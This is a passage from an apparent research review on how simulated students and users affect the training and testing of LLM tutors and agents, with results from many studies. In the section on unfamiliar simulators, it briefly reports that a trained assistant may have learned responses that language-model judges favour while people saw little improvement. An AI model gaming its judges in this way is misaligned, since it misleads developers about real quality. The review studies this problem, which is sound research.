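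The bound is also hard to apply to tutoring in free text. If returns range from 0 to 10, the bound is uninformative once the error per turn passes about 0.18, because it then exceeds 10, the largest possible gap. Students can express the same confusion in hundreds of ways, and the formula treats each wording as a different reply, so even a good simulator could have an error close to the maximum of 2. The bound is more useful as a reason to check early turns and long conversations carefully than as a way to calculate the gap.

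Wang and colleagues also trained a small Gemma model as an assistant for two tasks, editing documents and helping a simulated student with mathematics. They used two simulators, a prompted Qwen model and the same model fine-tuned on conversations in which a much larger Qwen model had played the user. The table gives averages over three runs. The editing score measures how closely the final document matches a reference text.

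| Training | Editing score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed conversation logs | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the editing assistant clearly worse than it was without training. In this experiment, the reward came from comparing the final document with the reference text, not from the simulator, so the damage must have come through the conversations. Wang and colleagues observed that prompted simulators, which had access to the target answer, accepted faulty work or gave the answer away. An assistant that learned to rely on such help would do badly with a user who didn't provide it.

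The other differences are less certain. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage in mathematics is smaller than the variation between runs with the prompted simulator, and its small lead over fixed logs in editing could also be due to chance. No people took part in the experiment. The large Qwen model that supplied the "human" conversations also played the user in the final test and judged the mathematics answers. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can perform worse when its training simulator differs from its test simulator, but not how either simulator compares with people.

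### Why optimization makes matters worse

The bound applies to one fixed policy, but training searches through many and favours those with the highest simulated returns. A policy can get a high simulated return because it is good or because the simulator overestimates its return, and training favours both equally.

If the real returns of 100 candidate policies and the simulator's errors in rating them are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the policy with the highest simulated return will appear to be about 3.5 points above average. Its real advantage will be about 1.8 points, so half of the apparent gain is simulator error. Reinforcement learning searches far more thoroughly than this. It can also steer the policy towards unusual conversations where the simulator is least accurate, so an error rate measured on ordinary conversations may no longer apply.

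In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) provide an example with a very simple student model, the Rasch model. They used records from four online learning datasets to compare policies for choosing exercise difficulty. A policy earned no reward for a wrong answer, and more reward for a right answer the harder the exercise was. They calculated the best policy according to the model, then compared the model's estimate of that policy's reward with an estimate from the students' recorded answers.

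| Dataset | Rasch calibration error | Existing policy (from records) | Rasch-optimal policy (from model) | Rasch-optimal policy (from records) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.032 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.111 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| RoboMission | 0.021 | 1.98 | 2.44 | 2.37 |
| Pix | 0.028 | 2.17 | 2.73 | 2.86 |

On the 2009 data, the model predicted a clear improvement, but the estimate from the records suggested that the policy was worse than the existing one. The Rasch model also fitted this dataset much worse than it fitted the other three datasets, on which the policy did well by both estimates. Optimizing against a simple student model can therefore work when the model fits, though the estimates from records also have errors.

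A simulator can mislead a policy even if it predicts answers as well as other simulators do. *EVOL* (2026) trained policies to recommend learning paths using one neural network as the student, then tested them on four others. All five networks had the same design and were about equally good at predicting whether students would answer correctly. They differed only in their random starting points and in the students whose data trained them. Yet their estimates of individual students' mastery agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.62), and policies from every training method performed worse on the other four networks. Real students probably differ from a simulator more than these networks differed from one another.

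### Testing a policy on several student models

*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) proposes testing each policy on several student models, not just the one used to design it. The results form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each model. A policy that does well on every model is a safer choice than one that excels on only one.

The table below illustrates this with the mastery example. A policy's score is the percentage of students who reach mastery, minus one point for each exercise. Initial mastery is 0.3 in every column.

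| Policy | Learning value 0.3 | Learning value 0.1 | Learning value 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 exercises | 88 | 62 | 46 |
| 15 exercises | 85 | 71 | 53 |
| 26 exercises | 74 | 69 | 56 |

For a developer unsure how fast real students learn, 15 exercises is a better choice than 8. It is 3 points worse in the first column, where 8 is best, but 9 and 7 points better in the other columns.

The 2017 paper applied the method to two earlier projects. One was a fractions tutor for fourth- and fifth-grade students. A single student model had predicted that a new adaptive policy would do well, but an experiment found no significant difference between the policies. The researchers could have seen this risk by first testing the policies on several student models. The other project used examples to teach people concepts, such as which numbers belong to a hidden category. In that project, the method could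 identify policies likely to help, and several of them had helped real learners.

Both case studies used experiments whose results were already known. The same researchers later used the method to choose a policy for a new experiment with the fractions tutor. The policy started with the problems that earlier students had finished fastest and skipped those whose skills a student seemed to have mastered. The models predicted it would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points. In the experiment, with 220 students, the average score was 7.97 under the new policy and 8.12 under the existing one. Gains from the first test to the last were slightly larger under the new policy, but the difference was not significant.

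The researchers found two likely reasons. The new students differed from those in the earlier data, and every model assumed that the time a problem takes doesn't depend on when it comes in the course. Earlier students were fast on some problems because they had already practised on many others. When the new policy put those problems first, students took much longer on them.

Agreement between models is therefore reassuring only if the models have different weaknesses. Using several language models as the columns may not ensure this, because Li and colleagues found that language models share errors in their difficulty ratings.

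### Have such policies helped real students?

In 2019, the same three researchers reviewed experiments that tested reinforcement learning policies on real students. *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) reports that 21 of 36 studies in the review found a policy that significantly outperformed every alternative tested. The review's own categories add up to 40 studies, but 21 is more than half of either number. Most of the studies had optimized their policies against a model of the student, so the results are relevant to simulators, although they predate simulators built from language models.

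In flashcard-style tasks, such as learning foreign vocabulary, the policies beat all the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies. Where topics built on one another, as in most school mathematics, no study found a policy that did. This may be because psychologists have good models of how people remember and forget separate facts, but not of how learning one topic affects learning another. If so, better student models should lead to better policies. The comparison can't prove this, because the flashcard studies also tended to involve beginners learning entirely new material.

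Weak baselines also contributed to the positive results. Of the studies that found a benefit for at least some students, 71% compared their policy only with a random order or with other reinforcement-learning policies that had no record of success. Only 3 of the 15 classroom studies found a policy that was significantly better overall. The review therefore gives some support for optimizing against student models, but much less for the claim that the resulting policies beat a good teacher's lesson plan.

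### Learning from real students instead

Developers can avoid simulator error by learning a policy from the records of real students, but those records show only what happened under the old policy. Girard and colleagues account for this by weighting each recorded decision. If the old tutor gave a hint 20% of the time and the new policy would do so 80% of the time, each recorded hint counts four times, and each decision not to give one counts a quarter. The weighted average reward estimates how well the new policy would have done, and calculating it requires no model of how students respond.

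On three of the four datasets, the best policies learned this way raised the estimated reward by 22% to 39%. The improvement was only about 7% on the 2009 ASSISTments data, where the old tutor had assigned a narrow range of difficulties to everyone. The records can't show how students would respond to difficulties the tutor almost never assigned. The reward measured immediate success on hard exercises, not learning, and nobody tested the new policies on students.

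In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used records to choose a policy for a fractions game, then tried it with 2,000 real students. It beat both a random order and one designed by experts, improving the reward by 32%, but the reward measured progress through the game, which is not the same as learning fractions.

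Weighting works much less well for long sequences of decisions. If the old tutor chose at random between two options ten times, a new policy with no randomness would match all ten choices for only 1 student in 1,024 on average, so records from 10,000 students would contain about ten relevant cases. Large platforms can avoid part of this problem by treating each decision separately. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used records to assess 43,000 possible responses to wrong answers, such as alternative hints.

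A policy can also learn while it teaches. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (Bassen, Balaji and colleagues, 2020) tested such a policy in an online course, and Riedmann and colleagues report that its learners gained more than those who followed an expert's schedule. Riedmann and colleagues were less successful with a reading app for German primary-school children. After each mistake, their policy chose between encouragement, a hint and the solution. It started from the records of 144 children and kept learning during a five-week trial with 56 others, about half of whom used a version with fixed, expert-written rules instead.

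The average percentile rose from 38 to 53 with the learned policy and from 34 to 51 with the fixed rules, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The learned policy made about 544 decisions per child and was still changing when the trial ended. A simulator could have supplied millions of decisions to learn from. The researchers planned the trial to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

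Developers should expect the benefits they are looking for to be small. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out that differences between tutoring policies are typically small, while students' prior knowledge varies widely and classroom samples are modest. The best policy may also differ between groups of students, as Gao, Yang and Chi note in *Get a Head Start*, which would make the relevant samples smaller still. If a course changes its policy only once a semester, developers have few chances to correct a mistake.

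Girard and colleagues combine the simulator with recorded data in one of their estimates, which starts with the student model's prediction and corrects it using the model's weighted errors on recorded answers. For the overrated policy on the 2009 data, the correction lowered the estimated reward from 0.79 to 0.62, slightly below the existing policy's 0.64. A developer could use the same check to reject a policy that looks good only in simulation.

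This works when a tutor chooses from a fixed list of exercises or hints. A tutor built from a language model writes its own messages, and past tutors will almost never have written the same messages, so there may be no recorded cases to weight. Developers can still train such a tutor on a fixed set of recorded conversations, but Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound for that approach, in which the possible loss grows as the new policy departs from the one that produced the records. Developers need either a simulator or real students to find out how students respond to messages that no earlier tutor has written.

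## Training experiments: what happens when the trained policy meets people?

Researchers can test how much a simulator matters by training the same assistant several times, changing only the simulator, and having people use each version. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this with a general-purpose assistant in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, and people preferred the version trained with a simulator that had learned from real users. Evidence for tutors is weaker because the experiments change several things at once or don't measure learning.

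### One assistant, different simulated users

All the main simulators in the experiment came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The role-playing simulator was prompted to act as a human user with a particular aim, such as making a text more concise. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on what real users wrote in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

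A smaller Qwen model (3 billion parameters) was then trained as the assistant, using reinforcement learning on conversations with one of the simulators. Each conversation had at most five user messages. Two other language models scored every finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward. These judges were given the user's aim, which the assistant had to work out. The starting model, judges and scoring rules were the same for every simulator.

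In the test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there, for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator vs no extra training | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs no extra training | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
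| Fine-tuned simulator vs role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the judges' average score in simulation from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people could hardly tell the trained assistant from the original.

Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator, so the confidence intervals cover chance differences between participants but not between training runs. Repeating the training could change the percentages somewhat. The study also measured only which reply people liked, and only in writing tasks, so it doesn't show whether a better simulator would produce a better teacher.

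### Personas and larger models

Suh and colleagues also tried to make role-play more realistic. One version started each conversation with a real user's opening message, and another added personas, such as an impatient user who wants short answers. They tested both versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements. Three language models not used in the training graded the replies.

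| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Wins against the original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play, 14B | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real opening messages, 14B | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas, 14B | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Role-play with personas, newer 14B model | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Role-play with personas, newer 32B model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 7B | 60.7% | 67.9% |
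| Fine-tuned, 14B | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 32B | 64.8% | 75.0% |

Adding personas to role-play closed about half of the gap between basic role-play and fine-tuning at the same model size. The human study included only basic role-play, so fine-tuning's advantage over the best role-play may be smaller than the 57.3% suggests. WildBench also favours the fine-tuned simulators somewhat, because its tasks and their training data both come from WildChat, though from different conversations.

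The paper concludes that larger models make fine-tuned simulators more useful but not role-playing ones, though its results are less clear-cut. Fine-tuned simulators did not improve significantly from 7 to 14 billion parameters, but they did from 14 to 32 billion. The step to 32 billion may also have helped role-playing simulators a little, since the resulting assistant won 53.3% of direct comparisons (±2.7 points). But the assistant trained on the largest role-playing model lost 57.4% of comparisons to the one trained on the fine-tuned 14B simulator.

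The advantage over basic role-play was greatest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, at 10 to 13 percentage points. The difference was not significant in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on solving the problem correctly. A mathematics tutor must both solve problems correctly and respond well to the student, so tutoring could follow either pattern.

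### Testing on unfamiliar simulators

An assistant may learn tricks that work only on the simulator it trained with. To check for this, Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on WildChat conversations from a different period and with different assistants. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

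| Simulator in the test | Original assistant | Trained on basic role-play | Trained on role-play with personas | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

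The assistants trained on basic role-play and on the fine-tuned simulator looked equally good when tested with basic role-play. When tested with fine-tuned simulators, they differed by about 10 points, and people also preferred the assistant that scored higher. In a similar comparison, the gap grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer, which fits the theory that early simulator errors affect everything that follows.

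The table is much less reliable for telling whether training helped at all. The assistant trained on basic role-play beat the original by 12 to 20 points with four simulators not used in its training, yet people had no clear preference between the two. This may be partly because the assistant had learned to produce responses that language-model judges favor, an advantage it keeps when the simulator changes.

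This weakens a similar result in *PEARL*, which trained a mathematics tutor to teach by asking questions. Its simulator divides each problem into pieces of knowledge and tracks which ones the student has mastered. Each simulated student also has five traits, including perseverance and attention. The simulator first chooses the student's action, such as attempting an answer or asking for help, and then writes the message.

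The tutor scored higher than the model it started from with all three simulators in the test:

| Simulator in the test | Starting model | *PEARL* tutor |
|---|---|---|
| *PEARL*'s own | 79.6 | 92.9 |
| MathDial student | 82.3 | 93.3 |
| SocraticLM student | 78.6 | 93.5 |

The improvement therefore does not depend on one simulator alone. But all three simulators use language models and may share faults, which also limits tests like the Robust Evaluation Matrix. The scores for *PEARL*'s own simulator are identical to those from the reward model used to train the tutor, so the test apparently replaced the simulated student but still used that reward model for scoring.

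Scores from an outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also showed a large improvement, from 69.1 to 84.2. Experienced teachers compared whole conversations without knowing which tutor was which. They preferred the trained tutor to its starting model 66% of the time, counting ties as half, but preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor. The students in these conversations were simulated, so the teachers could judge the tutor's messages but not their effect on a real child.

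*PEARL* also provides little evidence of how much its simulator contributed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained one tutor on example conversations collected with SocraticLM's simulator and another on conversations collected with their own. The tutors scored 79.4 and 81.5, only 2.1 points apart. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning and its reward design, and the researchers did not vary the simulator in that stage.

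The new simulator was not clearly more lifelike either. Given real tutoring conversations from Eedi, human experts told its replies from those of real students 61.8% of the time, compared with 63.3% and 65.3% for the two older simulators. Guessing would give 50%.

### StudentSim and the chess tutor

*StudentSim* is more relevant to calibration, because it trains a separate simulator for each real student. One student's records are usually too few to train a language model, so training has two stages. A small Qwen model first learns from the pooled records of many students, and a separate copy then trains further on each student's records. In chess, the first stage used 100,000 records from 100 players, and the second used 1,000 from each of 30 players. In mathematics, the second stage had only about 153 records per student.

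The paper gives each simulator two scores, fidelity and guidance. Fidelity measures how closely the simulator matches the student's own responses. In chess, this is the share of positions where the simulator chooses the player's actual move, and in mathematics, the share of questions where it picks the student's answer. In English writing, it is how closely the simulator's rate and types of error match the student's. Guidance is the share of cases in which the simulator reaches the corrected response after reading a tutor's advice.

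| Subject | Fidelity, *StudentSim* | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Guidance, *StudentSim* | Guidance, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| English writing | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The fidelity gain is large in chess and small in the other subjects. Even in chess, Maia2, a specialised model that predicts human moves from a player's rating, reached 0.45.

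The guidance score is harder to interpret because it does not compare the simulator's response to advice with a real student's. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the advice for the study, so the students in the records never saw it. If 60% of real players would find the right move after a hint, a perfectly faithful simulator would score about 0.60 and rank below GPT-5.4. Training on examples that end in the right answer may make simulated students too easy to teach.

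In the chess experiment, all three tutors started from the same model. One had no reinforcement learning, and the other two had reinforcement learning with a simulated student, either GPT-5.4 or *StudentSim*. The *StudentSim* tutor trained with the simulator from the pooled stage, so the experiment did not test whether simulating individual students helps. A chess engine measured how much the simulated student's move improved after the tutor's advice. Competitive chess players then rated the tutors' explanations without knowing which tutor had written them.

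| Tutor | No misleading factual error | Guidance quality (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| *StudentSim* as student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Eight players provided 74 ratings. The accuracy figures correspond to 56, 53 and 67 explanations out of 74, so the apparent harm from training with GPT-5.4 is a difference of three explanations and could easily be chance. The *StudentSim* tutor's lead is much harder to attribute to chance.

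It is less clear that the simulator caused that lead, because the *StudentSim* reward had two components that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. One reduced the reward when an explanation misdescribed the board, for example by mentioning a piece that wasn't there. The other scored whether the explanation followed the intended teaching style. The players' accuracy ratings measured factual errors, and their personalization ratings measured how well the explanation suited a student who prefers guiding questions. The tutor therefore improved most on the qualities that these two components rewarded.

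The *StudentSim* tutor scored only 0.23 points higher than the GPT-5.4 tutor on guidance quality, which had no component of its own. Better accuracy may explain part of that difference.

The paper treats the extra components as an advantage of a trained simulator because they read its internal representations, which a closed model such as GPT-5.4 does not expose. That is a reasonable practical argument, but a developer could also use an ordinary chess program to check an explanation against the board. To isolate the simulator's effect, researchers would need to train a tutor on *StudentSim* without the extra components, or add equivalent checks to the GPT-5.4 reward.

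The experiment also did not measure whether anyone got better at chess, and better-looking explanations do not always teach more. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found no detectable benefit from adding explanations of each student's own errors to generic ones, and neither kind reliably beat showing the correct answer. A tutor that used questions to guide students to the right answer after each error did improve learning, although those students spent nearly twice as long practising.

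### Simulated customers make agents look better

Developers also use simulators to test finished systems. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues examined this use with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, then ran 31 language-model simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

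The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to cooperate more and give more information at once. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people.

The study combines such comparisons in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover behaviour: communication style, sharing information, asking for clarification and reacting to errors. The others measure whether the agent succeeds equally often with simulated and real users, and whether the two give it similar ratings. For each behaviour, if M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate, the score is

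100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Success rates alone can hide most of this gap. Across tasks of different difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The agent's rate differed by 8.1 points between separate groups of people, so GPT-4o looks almost human on this measure. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 between groups of people.

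Changing the prompt did not easily fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5 mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more humanlike, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

A realistic simulator would not fix a bad measure of success. τ-bench marks a task as successful if the agent makes the expected changes to a database, but participants considered 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures to be successful. An agent trained on those marks could learn to avoid behavior that people consider successful, even if it trained with real customers.

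### Whom does the simulated user represent?

A simulator can match one group of people and misrepresent another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench on which a GPT-4o agent had averaged a 50% success rate with a simulated user. They then gave the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Participants | Agent success | Average gap from simulation (points) |
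|---|---|---|
| White Americans speaking Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Black Americans speaking African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The simulated average of 50% was nearly right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% in the first group and 33.4% in the second, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates did not differ significantly between countries, but the simulator matched Indian participants less well than young speakers of Standard American English.

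The size of the gaps in the last column calls for some caution because the researchers sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. An agent that failed five times may still succeed on the sixth, so its success rate on the "hardest" tasks would probably rise above 0% even if it tried them again with the same simulator. This could explain part of the 30.8% success rate that American participants had on those tasks, but it does not explain the difference between the two groups, who worked on the same pool of tasks.

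The results also depend on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of the human ones. People caused the failure themselves more often than simulated users did, for example by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. An agent trained on simulated users would get less practice at helping users recover from such mistakes.

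### Why fine-tuned simulators did badly on τ-bench

The τ-bench results seem to conflict with those of Suh and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues included four simulators fine-tuned to imitate users or human-like behaviour, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on the user side of WildChat, the same approach Suh and colleagues used for their successful simulator. It scored 62.0, well below most of the prompted models.

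Zhou and colleagues blame weak instruction-following. A τ-bench customer must keep track of order details and constraints over a long conversation, and UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with the fine-tuned simulators than with people, which could be mistaken for realism without reading the conversations. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the simulated user had only a general aim to follow, so these weaknesses would have mattered much less.

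The comparisons also differ. Suh and colleagues used the same base model with and without fine-tuning, which isolates the effect of fine-tuning. The τ-bench simulators came from different developers and differed in much more than fine-tuning. Most had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may have made it harder for them to follow long instructions. Small size is unlikely to be a general obstacle, since Suh and colleagues' 7B simulator worked almost as well as their 14B one.

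Finally, resembling people on average is different from being useful for training. UserLM-8B scored 80.0 for its reactions to errors, higher than GPT-4o's 72.4, and these reactions might be valuable in training even if the simulator does badly on other measures. Neither study tested whether a higher index predicts a better assistant after training.

The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning helps when the data come from the same kind of conversation and the simulator can still follow its instructions. The Eedi results fit this, since fine-tuning on real tutoring conversations improved most measures of realism in tutoring. A direct test for τ-bench would be to fine-tune a simulator on real customer-service conversations, train an agent with it, and then test the agent with people. Zhou and colleagues needed their participants' conversations for evaluation, so they did not use them for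 training.

### From calibration to learning

Even among studies of tutoring, few measure learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 88 studies of language-model tutors. Fourteen used simulated students, ten measured what people learned, and only one tested whether learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the others had different aims, such as evaluating a tutor's messages.

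No experiment described here varies only a simulator's IRT or BKT calibration, trains a tutor on each version and measures what real students learn. The claim that better calibration improves learning is therefore an inference. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, since a simulator with the wrong student learning rate can produce a poor teaching policy. Suh and colleagues also found that people preferred an assistant trained on a more realistic simulator, but their simulators differed in many ways, and they did not measure IRT or BKT calibration.

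The closest evidence on learning comes from *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, in which Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. Half practised on problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty for the other half.

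The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, highest attainable level and learning speed. Before each problem, it used these estimates to simulate many possible sequences of difficulty, then chose the first difficulty level in the best sequence. The researchers had set the learner model's other parameters using data from a pilot course. They did not use standard BKT because students rarely wrote a correct program on the first try, so BKT would have received almost only wrong answers and estimated that nobody was learning.

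In an analysis of 770 students, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final written exam without AI (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while more experienced students gained almost nothing.

A policy that plans with a model fitted to real students can therefore improve learning. But the experiment compared an adaptive order with a fixed one, so it cannot show whether a badly calibrated learner model would have done worse. The algorithm corrected its estimates using students' code edits and chatbot conversations, which might have compensated for a poor starting model. More time and more attempts at the problems seem to account for most of the gain, although the researchers caution that this analysis may not show cause and effect.

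Which kind of calibration matters also depends on how training uses the simulator. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) used a student model to predict the chance of a correct reply after each of several possible tutor messages. It combined this prediction with a rating of teaching quality to score each message, then used preference optimization to train the tutor towards the higher-scoring messages.

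For this kind of training, an accurate response to teaching matters more than an accurate average ability. If the student model overestimated every chance by 20 percentage points, the messages would stay in the same order, so the tutor would learn the same thing. But overestimating the chance only after long explanations would teach the tutor to write long explanations. A tutor that decides when a student has practised enough also needs the model to get the student's average ability right, because it compares estimated mastery with a fixed target.

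A direct test would use two simulators that differ only in their BKT learning parameter, one matching real students and the other three times too high. Researchers would train a tutor on each, assign students to the tutors at random, and test the students later without help. They would need about 700 students per tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations in test scores. A difference half as large would require about 2,800 per tutor. The smaller difference may be more realistic if both tutors adapt to students' answers.
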